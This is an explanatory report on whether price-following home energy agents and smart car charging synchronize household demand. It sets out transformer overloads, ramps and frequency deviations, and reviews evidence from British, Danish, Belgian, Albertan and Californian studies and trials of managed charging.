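# Can AI home energy agents synchronize demand and destabilize electricity grids?

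## How a grid stays balanced and what happens when many homes switch together

A home energy agent is software that decides when a home's car charger, heating, battery or appliances run, without asking the resident each time. The resident sets a requirement, such as a fully charged car by seven in the morning, and the software picks the hours. It usually picks the cheapest ones, which makes these devices price-responsive load, meaning equipment whose electricity use shifts automatically towards cheap hours. This lowers the household's bill. It can also help the electricity system by moving some demand to hours when wind and sunshine are plentiful, since nobody can control either.

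An hour that is cheap for one home is cheap for every home on the same tariff, so thousands of agents that receive the same prices can choose the same half-hour without communicating. This is called herding, and it can produce a rebound peak, a new peak in demand during hours that used to be quiet. The harm depends on how closely the start times coincide and which part of the grid carries the load.

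Great Britain's system operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), keeps supply and demand balanced across the whole grid. Its *Operability Strategy Report* (2026) cites a government projection of 10 to 12 gigawatts (GW) of flexible demand by 2030, up from 2.5 GW in 2025. Homes will supply only part of that, but NESO adds that its control room still has a limited view of any flexible demand.

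### Timers, optimizers and language models

The simplest way for a home energy agent to schedule a device is with a timer, for example one that starts it at half past midnight and stops it at half past four. British law requires every new private car charge point to come with pre-set off-peak charging hours, which the owner can accept, remove or change at first use, according to *Regulations: electric vehicle smart charge points* (2022), the government's guidance for sellers. A timer does not respond to prices but follows hours chosen beforehand, which are the manufacturer's choice if the owner keeps the default.

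A mathematical optimizer uses each day's prices to recalculate when appliances should run. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) use a typical one as a benchmark. It divides the day into 48 half-hour slots. For each appliance and slot, a variable equals 1 if the appliance starts in that slot and 0 if it does not. The program searches for the values that give the lowest daily bill, which is the price times the energy bought in each slot, summed over the day, minus the income from any solar power the home sells. Each appliance must start exactly once and finish before its deadline, and the total power of the appliances running at any moment must stay under the home's limit.

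That calculation doesn't include the neighbours' demand. Two homes with the same prices, car and deadline will get the same answer, except where equally cheap slots tie. The example home in the benchmark has a washing machine (2 kilowatts for two hours), a dishwasher (1.8 kW for an hour and a half) and a car charger (7.4 kW for six hours). The charger accounts for 44 of the roughly 51 kilowatt-hours, so most calculations of synchronized demand concern cars.

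In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions and carries them out through software tools. The resident types a request in ordinary words, and the model interprets it, fetches the data it needs and sets a start time. Jonah and colleagues give their agent six tools, including one that retrieves prices, one that finds the cheapest windows long enough to run an appliance, and one that books the appliance into a slot. They note that in most earlier systems, the model only translated the request, and a conventional optimizer or controller still made the decision.

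Synchronization depends on how much the choices vary from home to home. Timer settings vary only as much as owners change them, and optimizers' schedules vary with deadlines and equipment. A language model might add variety by interpreting similar requests differently or by choosing different slots among several that cost nearly the same. It might just as easily call the cheapest-window tool and take the top result, in which case it will behave much like the optimizer.

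### From the wholesale price to the device

Generators and retail suppliers trade electricity on the wholesale market in blocks of an hour or less, much of it a day ahead. The price tends to fall when wind and sun are abundant or when people are asleep. The supplier adds network charges, taxes and its own margin to the wholesale cost, and offers the household a tariff.

A flat tariff does not reflect the pattern of wholesale electricity prices. A time-of-use tariff reflects it roughly, with cheap and expensive hours fixed well in advance. Under real-time pricing, the retail price follows the hourly or half-hourly wholesale market. Octopus Agile, a British tariff of this type, has a separate price for each of the day's 48 half-hours, and the agent that Jonah and colleagues built downloads all 48 before it schedules anything. The agent then picks its slots and sends a start command to the charger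 or washing machine, which begins drawing power from the grid.

Time-of-use tariffs and real-time pricing can both lead many devices to run at once, but in different ways. Under a time-of-use tariff, the price drops sharply at the same minute every night, and the obvious way to program a device is to start it then. But all the cheap hours cost the same, so a car that needs three hours of charging in a six-hour window could start at any point in the first three hours at no extra cost. Under real-time pricing, the cheapest slots change from day to day, and the time when many devices run together can change with them, although a one-hour job and a six-hour job will not always have the same best starting time.

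Under real-time pricing, load that moves into a cheap hour tends to raise the wholesale price in that hour, an effect known as price feedback. The higher price may then shift some of the load to other hours. A time-of-use tariff lacks this feedback because its hours do not change with the market. Researchers disagree about how well price feedback keeps load from concentrating in cheap hours.

NESO sees early signs of batteries and electric cars responding to market signals and charging when prices are low. It expects the share of responsive demand to grow as smart meters spread and market-wide half-hourly settlement takes effect. This reform makes suppliers pay for what their customers use in each half-hour.

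### Why a transformer is smaller than the sum of its homes

The local transformer is the last device that lowers the voltage before electricity reaches a group of homes. It belongs to the network operator, the company that runs the local wires and transformers. No network operator builds one large enough for every home to use its maximum at once, because in ordinary life that never happens. One family is showering while another is cooking and a third is out. Customers would have to pay for a larger transformer and thicker cables that would stand almost idle.

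Engineers use the coincidence factor to measure how much the peak loads in a group overlap. It is the group's highest combined load divided by the sum of its members' individual peaks. A factor of 1 means that all members peak together.

If 120 homes share a transformer and 36 of them have a 7 kW car charger, the chargers' individual peaks add up to 252 kW. If no more than a quarter of the chargers ever run at once, their highest combined load is 63 kW and the coincidence factor is 0.25. Averaged over all 120 homes, that is about 0.5 kW per home, compared with 2.1 kW if every charger runs at once.

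A quarter is a reasonable figure if the drivers act independently. Suppose each of the 36 cars charges for three hours a day, at times unrelated to when the others charge. On average, four or five chargers are then running at once, and more than nine are running only about one per cent of the time. The chance of all 36 running at once is too small to matter over the life of any transformer. Real drivers are less independent, since many plug in when they get home from work, but their charging times still vary somewhat.

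A shared price signal can remove the scatter in charging times. If all 36 cars start charging at half past midnight, the coincidence factor of the chargers rises from 0.25 to 1, even though there are no more cars on the street and they use no extra energy. Most of the other demand in the homes has gone by then, which frees some capacity, but it may not be enough. A transformer with 150 kW to spare at night can carry the 63 kW of charging at a factor of 0.25, but at a factor of 1 the chargers draw 252 kW and put it 102 kW over its limit.

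### Local overloads, ramps and frequency deviations

This kind of overload harms the equipment in one street. The heat in a transformer's windings rises with the square of the current, so twice the current produces four times the heat, and heat ages the insulation. The damage takes time to build up. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), a study for the British energy regulator, describes the same principle for overhead lines, which have one rating for current that can flow indefinitely and a higher one for current lasting no more than 20 minutes. If the current stays too high, over-current protection disconnects the transformer or cable, and the homes it supplies lose power.

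Low voltage is a related problem. Voltage drops along a cable as current flows through it, so the homes at the far end receive the least. A 7 kW charger draws about 30 amperes at 230 volts, and a few dozen starting together can pull the voltage at the end of a street below the range for which appliances are designed. The effects are local. A transformer can overheat even when national supply and demand are balanced, and a spare power station elsewhere would not cool it.

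When the same switching happens across thousands of streets, it creates a ramp, a rise in national demand that generators and batteries have to follow. A million 7 kW chargers starting evenly over ten minutes would add 700 megawatts (MW) a minute, or 7 GW in total. In the summer of 2025, according to NESO, demand on the British transmission system fell to a record low of 12,912 MW. At that level, the chargers would raise demand by more than half. The operator can cover a ramp it has forecast by paying to have enough capacity ready, but an unexpected ramp is harder to cover. NESO cites suppliers setting low-price periods that trigger consumption, and aggregators, companies that control many homes' devices as one fleet, changing device settings without reporting it in real time. It also points to steep ramps at the boundaries between half-hour trading periods, where prices change.

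Any imbalance between supply and demand that generators and batteries fail to correct changes the grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles. The frequency is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. All homes on a connected grid share the same frequency, so a large enough deviation affects everyone. NESO aims to keep the British frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50. Bell explains that at 48.8 Hz, relays automatically begin to disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied, in up to eight stages as the frequency falls further. This last happened on 9 August 2019, in an event that affected over one million customers.

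Only a frequency deviation threatens a whole grid within seconds. An overloaded transformer blacks out a street, and a slow rise in demand mostly costs money unless the operator runs out of generating capacity to meet it.

Bell examined load switching under smart tariffs as a source of such deviations. As he understands it, the effect is already visible in British frequency records but is not yet large enough to require much additional reserve. He still recommended an investigation, because many loads switching together at the start of a trading period could cause large steps in demand. NESO bases its frequency risk calculations on generating unit breakdowns and network faults, and does not include price-driven switching as an event category.

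### How fast the frequency falls

The generators in conventional power stations are heavy machines that spin in step with the grid. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the energy stored in their rotation provides the missing power for the first moments, and they slow down. Engineers call this stored energy inertia and measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s), which can be treated here as gigawatt-seconds.

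The initial rate of change follows from the physics of spinning bodies. Rotational energy grows with the square of the speed, so a drop of one per cent in frequency releases about two per cent of the stored energy. Setting the energy released each second equal to the power shortfall gives

initial rate of frequency change = power step × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), NESO calculates that limiting the change in frequency to 0.5 Hz per second after a sudden loss of 1,800 MW requires 90 GVA.s of inertia. The figures are consistent, since 1.8 × 50 ÷ (2 × 90) = 0.5.

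If one million 7 kW chargers start at the same instant on a grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, demand jumps by 7 GW and the frequency begins to fall at 7 × 50 ÷ (2 × 120), or about 1.5 Hz per second. The stored energy is only 33 megawatt-hours, about what 550 electric cars with 60 kilowatt-hour batteries hold.

The figure of 120 GVA.s is realistic for Britain at a quiet time, since it was the minimum that NESO maintained as of March 2026. The energy regulator Ofgem has approved lowering that minimum to 110 and then 102 GVA.s (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026), and NESO plans to observe the system for at least ten weeks at each stage. At 102 GVA.s, the same million chargers would change the grid's frequency by 1.7 Hz per second. On a grid with ten times Britain's stored energy, they would change it by about 0.15 Hz per second.

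A grid with lower inertia can still be safe. Bell points out that any store of energy will do if there is enough of it and it can act quickly enough, and batteries now provide much of this fast response in Britain through a service called Dynamic Containment. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) says a battery must begin to respond within 0.55 seconds of a deviation and be able to reach full output within one second. That is slow for a frequency falling at 1.5 Hz per second, which, if nothing slowed the fall, would pass 49.2 Hz after 0.55 seconds and reach 48.8 Hz, the threshold for disconnecting customers, after about 0.8. NESO finds that the batteries usually respond faster than they must, which would slow the fall somewhat. The larger problem is the amount of response available, because in September 2025 NESO held on average around 1,200 MW of this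 service against falling frequency, about a sixth of the step.

A fall this steep would also make the shortfall worse. Some small generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too quickly, since a rapid change can mean that they have been cut off from the main grid. A national programme has replaced or reset most of these relays, but NESO still counts almost 400 MW of capacity with the sensitive type, including safety margins. Automatically disconnecting customers has a similar weakness, because it also removes the output of solar panels and other small generators in the districts it cuts off.

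A sudden start of chargers affects the grid like the loss of a power station, since both leave it short of power. In its *Operability Strategy Report*, NESO puts the largest sudden loss that it currently has to secure the system against at 1,400 MW, and it expects this to rise to the permitted 1,800 MW as larger plant connects. The 7 GW step from a million chargers is five times the present figure and nearly four times the future one. If 200,000 chargers started at once, they would match the 1,400 MW. This would disturb the grid somewhat less than losing a power station of that size, because a station that trips also takes its rotating mass off the grid.

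If the cars all stop charging when the cheap hours end, the grid has too much power and the frequency rises. The largest loss of demand that NESO can secure against is 1,500 MW, or about 214,000 chargers switching off at once.

A million chargers starting within the same second is an extreme assumption, because clocks differ and a car usually takes a few seconds to reach full charging power. Spread evenly over one minute, the 7 GW would arrive at 117 MW per second and exhaust 1,200 MW of fast battery response in about ten seconds, if nothing else reacted. Spread over ten minutes, the load would take more than a minute and a half to exhaust it. That would give the control room some time to call on other plant, and much more time if it had expected the load. A random delay before each device switches is meant to spread the load in this way. It does not change the energy used or the final level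 of demand, so a transformer serving 36 cars that all need several hours of charging will still end up supplying nearly all of them at once.

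## Overnight charging peaks in British homes with electric cars

Few British streets have enough electric cars yet to show what happens when most of them charge in the same cheap hours. Such cars are much more common in the Living Lab run by Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy research organisation, where more than 5,000 households share energy data and try out new products. Rowland, in *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, analysed smart meter data from 854 of these homes for a typical week in November 2024. Of those, 408 (about 48%) had an electric car and a home charger, compared with around 3% of homes across the country.

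Demand in homes without an electric car peaked between 17:00 and 17:30 and stayed low overnight, while demand in homes with one was highest in the middle of the night. It jumped at 00:30, when the cheap rate on the Octopus Go time-of-use tariff begins, and dropped at 05:30, when it ends. At roughly 50% electric car ownership, the night peak was twice the early evening peak. According to Rowland, it is around four times the evening peak in groups where every home has an electric car. The two ratios are consistent because adding an equal number of homes without electric cars, which use little at night, roughly halves the average night demand.

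Even these homes were far from all charging at once. Owners typically charge at home two or three times a week, so 29% to 43% of the cars are charging on an average night. On the earlier example street with 36 cars, that is 10 to 15 cars. If they start together, they draw 70 to 105 kW, which the transformer can carry. But Rowland warns that many more people might charge on the same night before a bank holiday weekend.

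### From 96 homes to two simulated networks

The Living Lab homes are scattered around the country, so no single transformer carried their combined load. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, estimated what would happen if such homes were neighbours. They recorded electric car charging at 96 households recruited from the Living Lab. An aggregator, ev.energy, scheduled each car to suit the household's own retail tariff, which typically had cheap hours from 23:30 to 05:30. It received no information about network load.

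The researchers applied real charging data to two simulated networks. The semi-urban network had 120 homes and a transformer rated at either 100 or 315 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, roughly the same as kilowatts for this purpose). The urban network had 205 homes and a transformer rated at 315 or 500 kVA. The researchers raised the share of homes with cars from 10% to 80%, and placed the cars near the transformer, far from it or at random. Homes without a car had the same basic demand in every scenario. At 80%, the urban network had 164 cars, so the simulation must have used data from some of the 96 homes more than once.

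Below 20%, the cars made little difference, and their charging was spread fairly broadly over the cheap hours. From about 20%, a distinct new peak formed around 01:00. Between 20% and 30%, it was about as high as the evening peak, and above 30% it was consistently higher. At most, it reached 4.0 times the evening peak in both the urban network and the semi-urban network with the 315 kVA transformer, but only 2.4 times in the semi-urban network with the 100 kVA transformer. Samende and colleagues attribute the difference to network characteristics and loading but do not explain how a smaller transformer would lower the ratio.

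The position of the cars had a negligible effect, which suggests that the timing of the charging caused the peak. New voltage dips also appeared at night, and the voltages on the network's three phases drifted further apart.

The 30% threshold was the same for both networks, all transformer sizes and all placements. Every scenario drew on the same 96 homes, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The threshold is also approximate. If each additional car added the same load at 01:00, a night peak that equalled the evening peak at 30% could be at most 2.7 times as high by 80%. A ratio of 4.0 means either that the night peak equalled the evening peak nearer 20%, or that the homes added later charged more heavily.

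A transformer may have enough capacity for a night peak higher than the evening peak. But the load curves the researchers compare are averages over many days, so the peak would have been higher on some nights.

The peak in the simulations came half an hour after the spike in Rowland's meter data. Samende and colleagues link the simulated peak to the lowest-priced period in the tariffs that the aggregator used. Overlapping charging sessions may also have contributed, because a car that starts at 23:30 and needs two hours is still charging at 01:00, when cars on tariffs with cheap periods starting at 00:30 are charging too. The two sets of results support each other, but they are not independent because both come from Living Lab volunteers.

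### Why the aggregator did not spread the charging

ev.energy controlled 96 cars and could have started some at 23:30 and others at 02:00. The price was the same throughout the cheap window, so this would not have changed customers' bills. The aggregator's task was to lower each customer's bill, which gave it no reason to prefer a staggered schedule, and the homes did not actually share a transformer.

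Even a single company can therefore cause herding if it solves the same problem separately for each customer. Aggregators may still be able to spread charging, but the trial shows that putting one in charge is not enough if its instructions don't refer to the combined load.

Billing each household for its own peak does not fully solve this either. *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (2026) presents simulations of Swedish networks in which every car is electric. When cars charged according to the wholesale price alone, the peak at the median transformer more than doubled. Adding a fee on each household's highest demand cut that peak by 36%, but households still responded to the same prices and charged their cars in the same night hours. In networks with 6 to 150 customers, the cars added 2 to 3.5 times as much to the peak as they did under recorded charging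 habits. The fee worked better where a transformer served only a few customers, because a single household largely determines the peak there.

### Evidence from Denmark, Belgium and the United States

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of price-responsive car charging and local grids, only six of which used field experiments or meter data. Five of those six found a new peak, including the British trial and a randomized experiment in Alberta. The exception was a Dutch experiment at public charging stations, where the network charge varied with the load on the transformer.

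The clearest case of an actual overload comes from Denmark. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (Brylle, Andersen and Madsen, 2026) examined the metered load of a residential substation in an area with many electric cars. The load reached up to 50% above the transformer's rating. Of the hours when it exceeded the rating, 76% fell between midnight and 06:00, and almost none between 17:00 and 21:00, when electricity was most expensive.

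The Danish price combines an hourly wholesale price with a network charge that has fixed cheap hours. Both are usually low at night, so the data cannot separate their effects. According to Hirth, the residential data cover one week in April 2025. Brylle and colleagues use the substation to argue for network charges that follow local conditions, and they do not present it as typical. This case shows that night charging can push a real transformer past its rating, but not how often this happens.

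The Belgian evidence covers many more homes, but does not measure the combined demand of an actual street. In *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders*, Becker, Smet and colleagues (2024) used 2022 smart meter records from 42,089 homes in Flanders, including 1,924 with an electric car. They drew groups of records at random, added up the demand for each quarter-hour as if the homes shared a cable, and noted the highest total of the year. They repeated this 10,000 times for each home type and group size.

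For groups of 40 homes with neither an electric car nor a heat pump, the peak usually came around 18:00 on a cold winter day. When all 40 had an electric car, many peaks moved to between 22:00 and 01:00. Among homes with chargers faster than 6.5 kW, the peak most often came between 22:00 and 23:00. Becker and colleagues suspect this reflects a long-standing Belgian habit of waiting for the cheaper night tariff. They did not test this explanation, and they note that the night discount had recently shrunk.

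In the Flemish data, the coincidence factor was about 0.4 for ten homes with cars and 0.2 for 250, close to the values for homes without them. In groups of 250, the peak per home was about twice as high with cars, at 2 kW instead of 1 kW, because each home's own peak was larger, not because the peaks overlapped more. This result doesn't fit the simplest account of herding. Timers evidently started consumption in many homes, but at different times. The data therefore support the idea that the peak moves into the night, but show much less synchronization than the jump at 00:30 in British homes.

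An older American study, *Impact of Electric Vehicle customer response to Time-of-Use rates* (Jones, Vining and colleagues, 2022), isolates the effect of starting to charge as soon as the cheap period begins. It simulated ten distribution lines in one metropolitan area with the number of electric cars expected in 2030, about 13% of all US cars and light trucks. The expensive period ran from noon to 19:00. When cars charged mainly at home and started as soon as it ended, the peak on residential lines was 20% higher than with the same cars and no time-of-use tariff. The peak was 5% lower than without the tariff if they started at random times within the cheap hours.

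The timing helps explain why so few cars made such a difference. At 19:00, people are still cooking and using air conditioning, so charging adds to an already high load. In Britain, where a cheap period might start around midnight, charging has to fill the gap between night and evening demand before it can raise the peak. The American model covers medium-voltage lines but not the low-voltage cables to homes, so it cannot show which local transformers would overload.

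### How far early adopters represent later ones

Most of these measurements come from unusual households. The Living Lab consists of volunteers, and the Flemish customers had asked for detailed metering. In the Flemish sample, 76% had solar panels, compared with 18% of the whole population.

A larger British sample has the same weakness. In *Assessing Flexibility Activity in SSEN's Licence Areas phase 2*, Madrid and Verma (2026) analysed nine months of data from about 62,000 smart meters at three suppliers, in homes served by Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), a network operator in northern Scotland and southern England. At two of the suppliers, customers used about 39% of their electricity between midnight and 06:00, compared with 14% for a standard household. The median customer there used only 26% to 28% in those hours, so the average is raised by a group of heavy night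 users, some of whom may have been charging home batteries. The sample covers under 2% of the homes in SSEN's areas, and Madrid and Verma think it probably consists of early adopters who are wealthier and pay more attention to their energy use.

Early adopters may synchronize their charging more than later buyers. People who buy an electric car early and join an energy trial are also more likely to choose a special tariff and set up automatic charging. A later buyer might stay on a flat tariff and plug in whenever the battery is low. But automation could increase synchronization among later buyers too. A driver with no interest in tariffs may keep the off-peak hours the manufacturer set, and a more convenient home energy agent would make it easier for everyone to follow the lowest price.

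Future tariffs are even harder to predict than the drivers. The British simulations combine electric car ownership of 30% or more with tariffs designed when few homes had electric cars. Suppliers would have reason to change those tariffs if millions of electric cars raised wholesale prices in the cheap hours. Rowland expects they will have to, and suggests varying the cheapest hours from home to home. But a street could have a peak before 30% of homes nationally have an electric car, because ownership will reach that level earlier in some places. Hirth, who is otherwise sceptical of large rebound peaks, also finds them in simulations where electric cars are locally concentrated.

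### Paying aggregators to spread demand

Samende and colleagues propose a service that pays aggregators to take the local network into account. The network operator allocates each aggregator a share of the capacity, based on its past demand and current conditions. The aggregator should keep its load between 40% and 70% of that allocation. It earns a fixed payment for each kilowatt-hour used while it stays within the allocation. It can lose part of the payment if it goes over, and it receives a bonus for spreading its demand more evenly.

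The idea grew out of SSEN's decades-old practice of switching storage heaters in northern Scotland by radio, at times chosen to limit how many run at once. SSEN plans to end this practice, but parts of the network still depend on it. According to SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services* (2024), a workshop in the project's first phase had already found that herding could be a problem for a replacement based on payments.

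SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services Allocated Capacity Detailed Design* (2024) explains the payments with an example. An aggregator's customers used 71 kilowatt-hours in their busiest half-hour, which is an average of 142 kW, so SSEN allocates it 142 kW. To measure how evenly they use electricity over the day, SSEN calculates

diversification factor = total energy used ÷ (energy in the busiest half-hour × number of half-hours)

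The customers used 1,855 kilowatt-hours that day, which gives a factor of 1,855 ÷ (71 × 48), or 54%. If they used the same energy with no more than 47 kilowatt-hours in any half-hour, the factor would rise to 82%. SSEN pays for improvement only up to 80%, so it would pay for 26 percentage points. At illustrative rates of 1p per kilowatt-hour and 40p per percentage point, the aggregator would earn £18.55 for staying within its allocation and £10.40 for the improvement, or about 1.6p per kilowatt-hour in total.

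A cheap night tariff limits how far an aggregator can improve its load factor. If it controls only cars and charges them only in a six-hour window, it uses 12 of the day's 48 half-hours. Even perfectly level charging in that window gives a load factor of 25%. To do better, it must move some charging into more expensive hours. Energy Systems Catapult's *Innovative demand management for Net Zero networks* cites prices of about 9p per kilowatt-hour at night and 33p at peak times. The 24p difference is about fifteen times what the aggregator earns in SSEN's example.

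Samende and colleagues describe how the service would work but report no charging results from it and leave real-time use to future work. Energy Systems Catapult describes the wider trial, which included 165 homes with electric cars, heat pumps or storage heaters. In five live rounds between December 2024 and June 2025, the homes' devices received price or control signals, and their actual demand fed into a simulated substation. The rounds tested allocated capacity and a version in which aggregators responded to current congestion.

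The national tariffs largely overrode the local signals. In the last round, some drivers let their charging software work as if they had a flat tariff, and peak charging fell by up to about 50%, so the cars had room to charge at other times. The drop doesn't show how much the local payments contributed, because removing the cheap window would have spread out the charging by itself.

Energy Systems Catapult recommends setting schedules a day ahead for regular use, because responding to congestion in near real time proved complicated. No real substation has yet depended on the service to stay within its limits. In March 2025, SSEN (2025) announced that it would award no further contracts through the purchasing system it had set up for the trials.

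## Off-peak prices compared with central scheduling in Alberta and California

The aggregator in the British trial scheduled each car for its owner's tariff alone, and the cars charged together. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Alberta, Canada, that compared off-peak prices with software designed to keep a group of cars under a shared limit. The researchers worked with FortisAlberta, a network operator, and Optiwatt, whose app can control when a car charges. They recruited drivers through social media and other advertising, and paid them 50 Canadian dollars for joining and another 100 for completing the programme at the end of 2023. The drivers who signed up had 202 electric cars.

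All the households paid a flat rate for electricity. In July 2023, after about three months of monitoring, the researchers randomly divided the cars into three groups. Nothing changed for the 62 cars in the control group. Drivers of the 70 cars in the time-of-use group received 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10:00 and 14:00 or between 22:00 and 06:00, which lowered the price in those hours by about 19%. Drivers of the 70 cars in the managed group received the same 3.5 cents for home charging at any hour, provided they let Optiwatt shift the charging to other times. They could press a "Charge Now" button to start at once, but then lost that day's reward.

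Few transformers in Alberta serve several electric cars yet, so the researchers created "virtual transformers" by combining the charging of ten cars from the same group, as if the homes were neighbours. Each day, they gave each one a random limit between 12 and 24 kW. Subtracting the usual demand of ten homes without electric cars left enough headroom for one to three cars to charge at once. Any charging above this headroom counted as a capacity violation. With 14 kW of headroom, for example, an hour of charging at 21 kW is a violation of 7 kWh.

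### How the managed cars took turns

Drivers in the control and time-of-use groups did not know about the virtual transformers, which served only to measure their combined load. In the managed group, the limits determined when the cars charged. Each driver entered a target charge level and a departure time in the app, which assumed 8:30 on weekdays if the driver set no time. Optiwatt's software then sequenced the ten cars so that each reached its target by its departure time and their combined charging stayed within the headroom. If this was impossible, the software allowed a violation.

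Suppose the limit for the day is 20 kW, and the ten homes use 12 kW until 22:00 and 6 kW afterwards. Five cars have plugged in by 19:00, and each needs three hours at 7 kW. The homes leave 8 kW before 22:00, enough for one car, and 14 kW afterwards, enough for two. One car can charge from 19:00 to 22:00, two more from 22:00 to 01:00, and the last two from 01:00 to 04:00, without the load ever exceeding 20 kW. An off-peak reward gives all five drivers a reason to start at 22:00 instead. If they all do, the load is 41 kW, about twice the limit, for three hours.

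### Correlation and the size of a transformer

Bailey and colleagues explain the problem with a sizing formula that Marcel Boiteux and Paul Stasi developed in the 1960s:

required capacity = sum over all homes of (q + λ × K × σ)

Here q is a home's average demand, and σ, its irregularity, is how far demand typically swings around that average. K measures how closely the home's swings coincide with those of the whole group, and reaches 1 when they coincide completely. The planner chooses λ, a safety margin. A car charger raises σ because it draws much more power than other appliances. Its effect on K is less obvious, since a car can charge at almost any time while parked.

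This example uses ten homes, counts only their 7 kW chargers and sets λ to 2. If each charger runs for a fifth of the day, q is 1.4 kW and the standard deviation σ is 2.8 kW. When the charging times are unrelated, many of the swings cancel out, and K is about 0.32, or one divided by the square root of ten. The required capacity is then 10 × (1.4 + 2 × 0.32 × 2.8), or about 32 kW, enough for four chargers at once. If a shared cheap period makes all ten cars charge in the same hours, K rises to 1 and the required capacity becomes 10 × (1.4 + 2 × 1 × 2.8), or 70 kW, the full power of all ten chargers. A partial overlap with a K of 0.45 requires about 39 kW.

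Cars in a group this small can also charge at the same time by chance. *Smooth Operator?* (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025) plots charging from the Alberta experiment over five weekdays. The average load per car followed a similar curve each day in a group of 100, but in groups of ten it varied widely between groups and between days.

### What happened to the load

Even the small reward changed when people charged. Compared with the control group, the time-of-use group did 48% less home charging in peak hours (here, the 12 hours without a reward) and 54% more in off-peak hours. The managed group's charging times changed much less, because its software only had to keep the cars' charging within the headroom, without moving all of it out of the evening.

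The table shows how capacity violations changed relative to the control group. The starting values are averages per virtual transformer, in kilowatt-hours per hour.

| Group | Peak hours before | Change | Off-peak hours before | Change | Change over all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-use | 1.10 | −70% | 0.72 | +133% | +10% |
| Managed | 1.09 | −66% | 0.74 | −20% (not statistically significant) | −47% |

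The 133% increase applies only to off-peak hours. Over the whole day, violations in the time-of-use group rose by only about 10%, because the reward also removed most of the evening overload. But the rebound peak was worse than the peak it replaced, with off-peak violations averaging about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per hour after the reward, compared with 1.1 in peak hours before it. Violations jumped when the off-peak period began at 22:00.

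Managed charging reduced evening violations almost as much as off-peak prices did, without creating new ones at night, so total violations fell by roughly half. Rapson and Shaffer put the reduction at about 80%, which is more than the experiment's estimates imply.

The researchers had chosen many tight limits so that the software would often have to act. Ordinary transformers would have fewer violations, and they can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods. The highest load on each virtual transformer, including the homes' other demand, is a measure that does not depend on the chosen limits. On average, it was 24% higher in the time-of-use group than in the control group, and 17% lower in the managed group.

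The 24% increase is much smaller than the doubling that complete overlap would cause in the sizing example. It is closer to the rise from 32 to 39 kW, although the measured loads also include household demand, which makes the percentage increase from the cars smaller. Evidently many cars did not need charging on the same night or did not start at the same time.

The study may understate the effect because real neighbours are often more alike than ten randomly chosen drivers. But when Bailey and colleagues regrouped the cars by charging habits, the effect of the time-of-use reward stayed about the same. The small size of the reward may also have limited the response. A stronger response is plausible in Ontario, where one tariff has a 22-cent difference between peak and off-peak prices.

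The gap between the time-of-use and control groups widened as the researchers increased the simulated group from two to ten cars. A North American transformer often serves fewer than a dozen homes, while those in the British simulations served more than 100. Chance differences between drivers average out in larger groups, but a shared price still encourages them to charge at the same time. The relative increase might therefore be greater on a British transformer, unless its drivers use a wider range of tariffs.

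### Overrides and dropouts in the managed group

Drivers rarely overrode the charging schedule, doing so in 44 of 5,743 managed sessions at home, or 0.8%. An override button was always available, but drivers could not switch off scheduling altogether without leaving the programme.

However, 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group left the programme, compared with nine of 70 in the time-of-use group and three of 62 in the control group. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection to the app. For most of the experiment, Tesla did not support connections by other companies' software. After Optiwatt repeatedly failed to reach Tesla's system, drivers had to reset their passwords in both systems, and the drivers of these nine cars did not. The problem affected the managed group most because its software contacted the cars more often.

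Excluding the nine password failures, 11 of 61 managed cars (18%) left, which is not statistically different from the time-of-use group. But drivers who like a service will usually reset a password, so some of the nine may also have been dissatisfied. To test how much the departures affected the results, the researchers replaced the charging of each car that left with that of a randomly chosen control car. The estimated reduction in the managed group's evening violations shrank from 0.72 to 0.62 kilowatt-hours per hour, while the difference from the time-of-use group in off-peak hours hardly changed.

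The researchers also invited the 59 drivers remaining in the control group to try managed charging for six months, with a one-time payment of 0, 75 or 150 dollars. Of the 35 who replied, 34 accepted, and 28 of those were still taking part at the end. The payment made no clear difference. These drivers had already spent months in a charging study, so their high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how people who had never signed up for one would respond.

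### An offer to 12,174 Californian households

Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, worked with Peninsula Clean Energy, a non-profit electricity supplier in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco. Their experiment drew on its whole customer base and included 12,174 households that were known to own an electric car, lived in single-family homes and had no solar panels. The researchers assigned the offers at random without requiring households to agree to take part first.

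More than 5,400 of the households received an email inviting them to join managed charging through ev.energy, the company that also scheduled the cars in the British trial. The emails offered $0, $5, $20 or $40 a month. Other households were invited only to share their charging data, or to try a time-of-use tariff with a larger gap between peak and off-peak prices.

Without payment, 1.0% of households enrolled in managed charging. The share was just over 2% at 5 dollars, just over 4% at 20 dollars and 4.6% at 40 dollars, a payment equal to about 15% of the average monthly electricity bill. Doubling the payment from 20 to 40 dollars raised enrollment only slightly.

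Reluctance to share data explains part of the low enrolment. About 2% of households asked only to share data agreed, twice the share that accepted unpaid managed charging. Apparently, some of those willing to be monitored did not want to give up control or expected the service to be a nuisance. Enrolment in the steeper time-of-use tariffs was also low, at 3% to 4%, so many people may have ignored an email from their electricity supplier.

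Each time enrolled drivers plugged in at home, they could choose whether to let ev.energy manage the session, and they received the monthly payment either way. About 20% of enrolled households never used the managed feature, and the others used it sporadically. Across all households that received an offer, Burlig and colleagues ruled out a reduction of more than 0.05 kilowatt-hours per household per hour in electricity use between midnight and 04:00.

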